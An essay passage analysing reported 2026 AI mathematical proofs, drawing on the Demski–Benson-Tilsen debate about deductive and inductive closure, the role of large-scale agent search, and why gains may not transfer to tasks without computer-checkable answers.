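
In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen debated how far language models could get beyond what people already know. Demski used the term "deductive closure" for everything that follows from some combination of existing knowledge. The "inductive closure" also includes whatever we can infer by generalising from known cases, as models did when they worked out a function from examples of its inputs and outputs in experiments by Treutlein and colleagues. These conclusions then serve as premises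 for more deduction and induction.

Every theorem follows from axioms that mathematicians already accept, so all three proofs lie within the deductive closure. In 2025, Demski doubted that models like those of the time could reach very far into it. When asked to prove a new theorem, they typically gave a plausible argument with a basic error, often that of assuming what they were supposed to prove. The results of 2026 largely remove that doubt for mathematics, at least when a computer checks the proof.

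The deductive closure contains every provable theorem, however original its proof, so a problem inside it can still be hard. Finding a proof can also require induction. Claude suggested a chain of length √X by extending an analogy from another number system, and a deduction later confirmed the guess. In empirical science, someone who infers a law of nature from observations can't prove it and has to test it on new observations. None of these results shows how well a model would do that.

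Benson-Tilsen argued in the same debate that models perform poorly on truly novel or creative tasks, and do much less on them than a person who could match the models on everything else would. Demski agreed that this was true of models at the time, but it no longer holds for solving new problems in mathematics. The proofs that combine distant fields are what one would expect from a person who knew the whole literature.

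Benson-Tilsen's underlying concern was whether models can originate ideas instead of copying them. Moshkovitz's description of the new code is the most direct evidence that they can, although specialists still have to work out how the code relates to earlier constructions. Benson-Tilsen also pointed out that models need far more data than people to learn the same thing, and a proof produced by a model trained on much of the mathematical literature is not evidence for or against that.

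### Trained weights and search

The Navier–Stokes proof also shows how much computation can go into a single answer. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they did the equivalent of about 100 years of work by one agent. Claude's earlier and smaller result on the zeros of the zeta function involved 60 subordinate agents and 650 failed ideas, according to Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*. Such results are evidence of what a trained model can achieve with a large search and a way to reject errors, but not of what it can compute in one pass through its layers, or even of what one agent could do in an afternoon.

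Zador compares the approach to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining enormous numbers of moves. The comparison is useful, but search alone would not have been enough. If a proof takes 20 steps and each step has ten plausible options, there are 10²⁰ possible paths, far too many to try. If training lets the model narrow each choice to two options, only about a million paths remain, or roughly 100 for each of 10,000 agents. Training makes the search feasible, but the agents still have to search because the model cannot immediately identify the right option at every step.

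Checking can reduce the work further, because agents can build on a lemma once they have proved it. But a computer can verify only that a step is valid, and most valid steps don't help solve the problem. The model therefore still needs some intuition about which steps are promising. A wrong guess wastes only computation, as long as something detects it.

The published proofs also leave out failed attempts. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who said after the company announced its ten solutions that it had tried other major problems "without success". Without a full list of attempts, nobody outside the company can calculate a success rate.

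### Work that a computer cannot check

These successes may not carry over to tasks without a clear test of success. Williams suggests that the intelligence needed to solve the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggle to plan a wedding. The AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself.

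Models can be expected to do better on tasks that a computer can check than on open-ended ones, for two reasons. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can score the attempts, and search depends on recognising a good result. If one attempt in 1,000 is good, a perfect checker will accept only that one. A judge that is right 99 per cent of the time will probably accept it too, but will also accept about ten of the 999 bad ones, so only about one in 11 accepted attempts will be good.

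Demski pointed out that models trained on tasks with checkable answers also improved on many other tasks. But the proofs cannot show how far that improvement extends, because people had already chosen the questions and agreed on what would count as an answer.
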